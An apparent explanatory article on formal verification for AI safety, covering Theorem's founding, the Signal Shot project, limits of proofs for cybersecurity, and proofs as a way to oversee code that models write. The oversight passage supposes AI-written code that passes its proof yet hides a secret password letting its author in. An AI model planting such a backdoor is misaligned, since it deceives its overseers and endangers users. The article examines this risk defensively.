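Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led the work on compact proofs about small transformers, founded Theorem. According to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Gross already had experience deploying verified code at large scale. Their move from networks to software makes technical sense because programmers divide code into functions and loops, usually for reasons that a proof can use. The weights of even a tiny transformer are irregular, so Gross and Agrawal had to allow for the worst case at every step of their earlier proofs.

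Max Tegmark has made a similar move. In 2023 he wanted proofs to govern everything that powerful AI does. His Beneficial AI Foundation is now working with Signal and Lean FRO on Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its source code in Lean. His slides show the foundation's progress on the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek. Verified messaging is a much smaller goal, but other people can inspect the result.

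### What the proofs offer AI safety

The most direct benefit is security. Models that can find hundreds of flaws also help attackers, but a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. It seems too hopeful to say, as Rob McHenry of DARPA does in a quotation published by Runtime Verification, that formal methods and language models together could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names three barriers: missing tools, high costs and the difficulty of getting anyone to adopt verified code. AI mainly lowers the costs, so adoption would remain difficult. For example, a power company that is slow to install updates will probably be slow to install verified ones too.

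AI laboratories could use the same methods on their own systems. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* lists the software for training, testing and running models as a possible target. For example, a proof about the program that protects a model's weights from theft could support a safety case.

Proofs may also help people supervise code that models write. Agrawal told VentureBeat that Theorem wants everyone to be able to oversee an AI as capable as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. If the model has to supply a proof, a person can read the specification instead of the program. The proof covers only the properties in the specification, so a program proved never to crash could still contain a secret password that lets its author in.

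These proofs do not establish how a model will behave. Engineers might prove that a chatbot's server does every multiplication correctly and never shows one user's conversation to another, but the server would still deliver any false or harmful answer the model produced. Ruling out such answers would require a definition of "harmful" and a proof about the model's weights. Keles compares software to a car, in which the engine has a precise job but no formula defines a comfortable seat. A good chatbot answer, like a comfortable seat, is hard to define formally.
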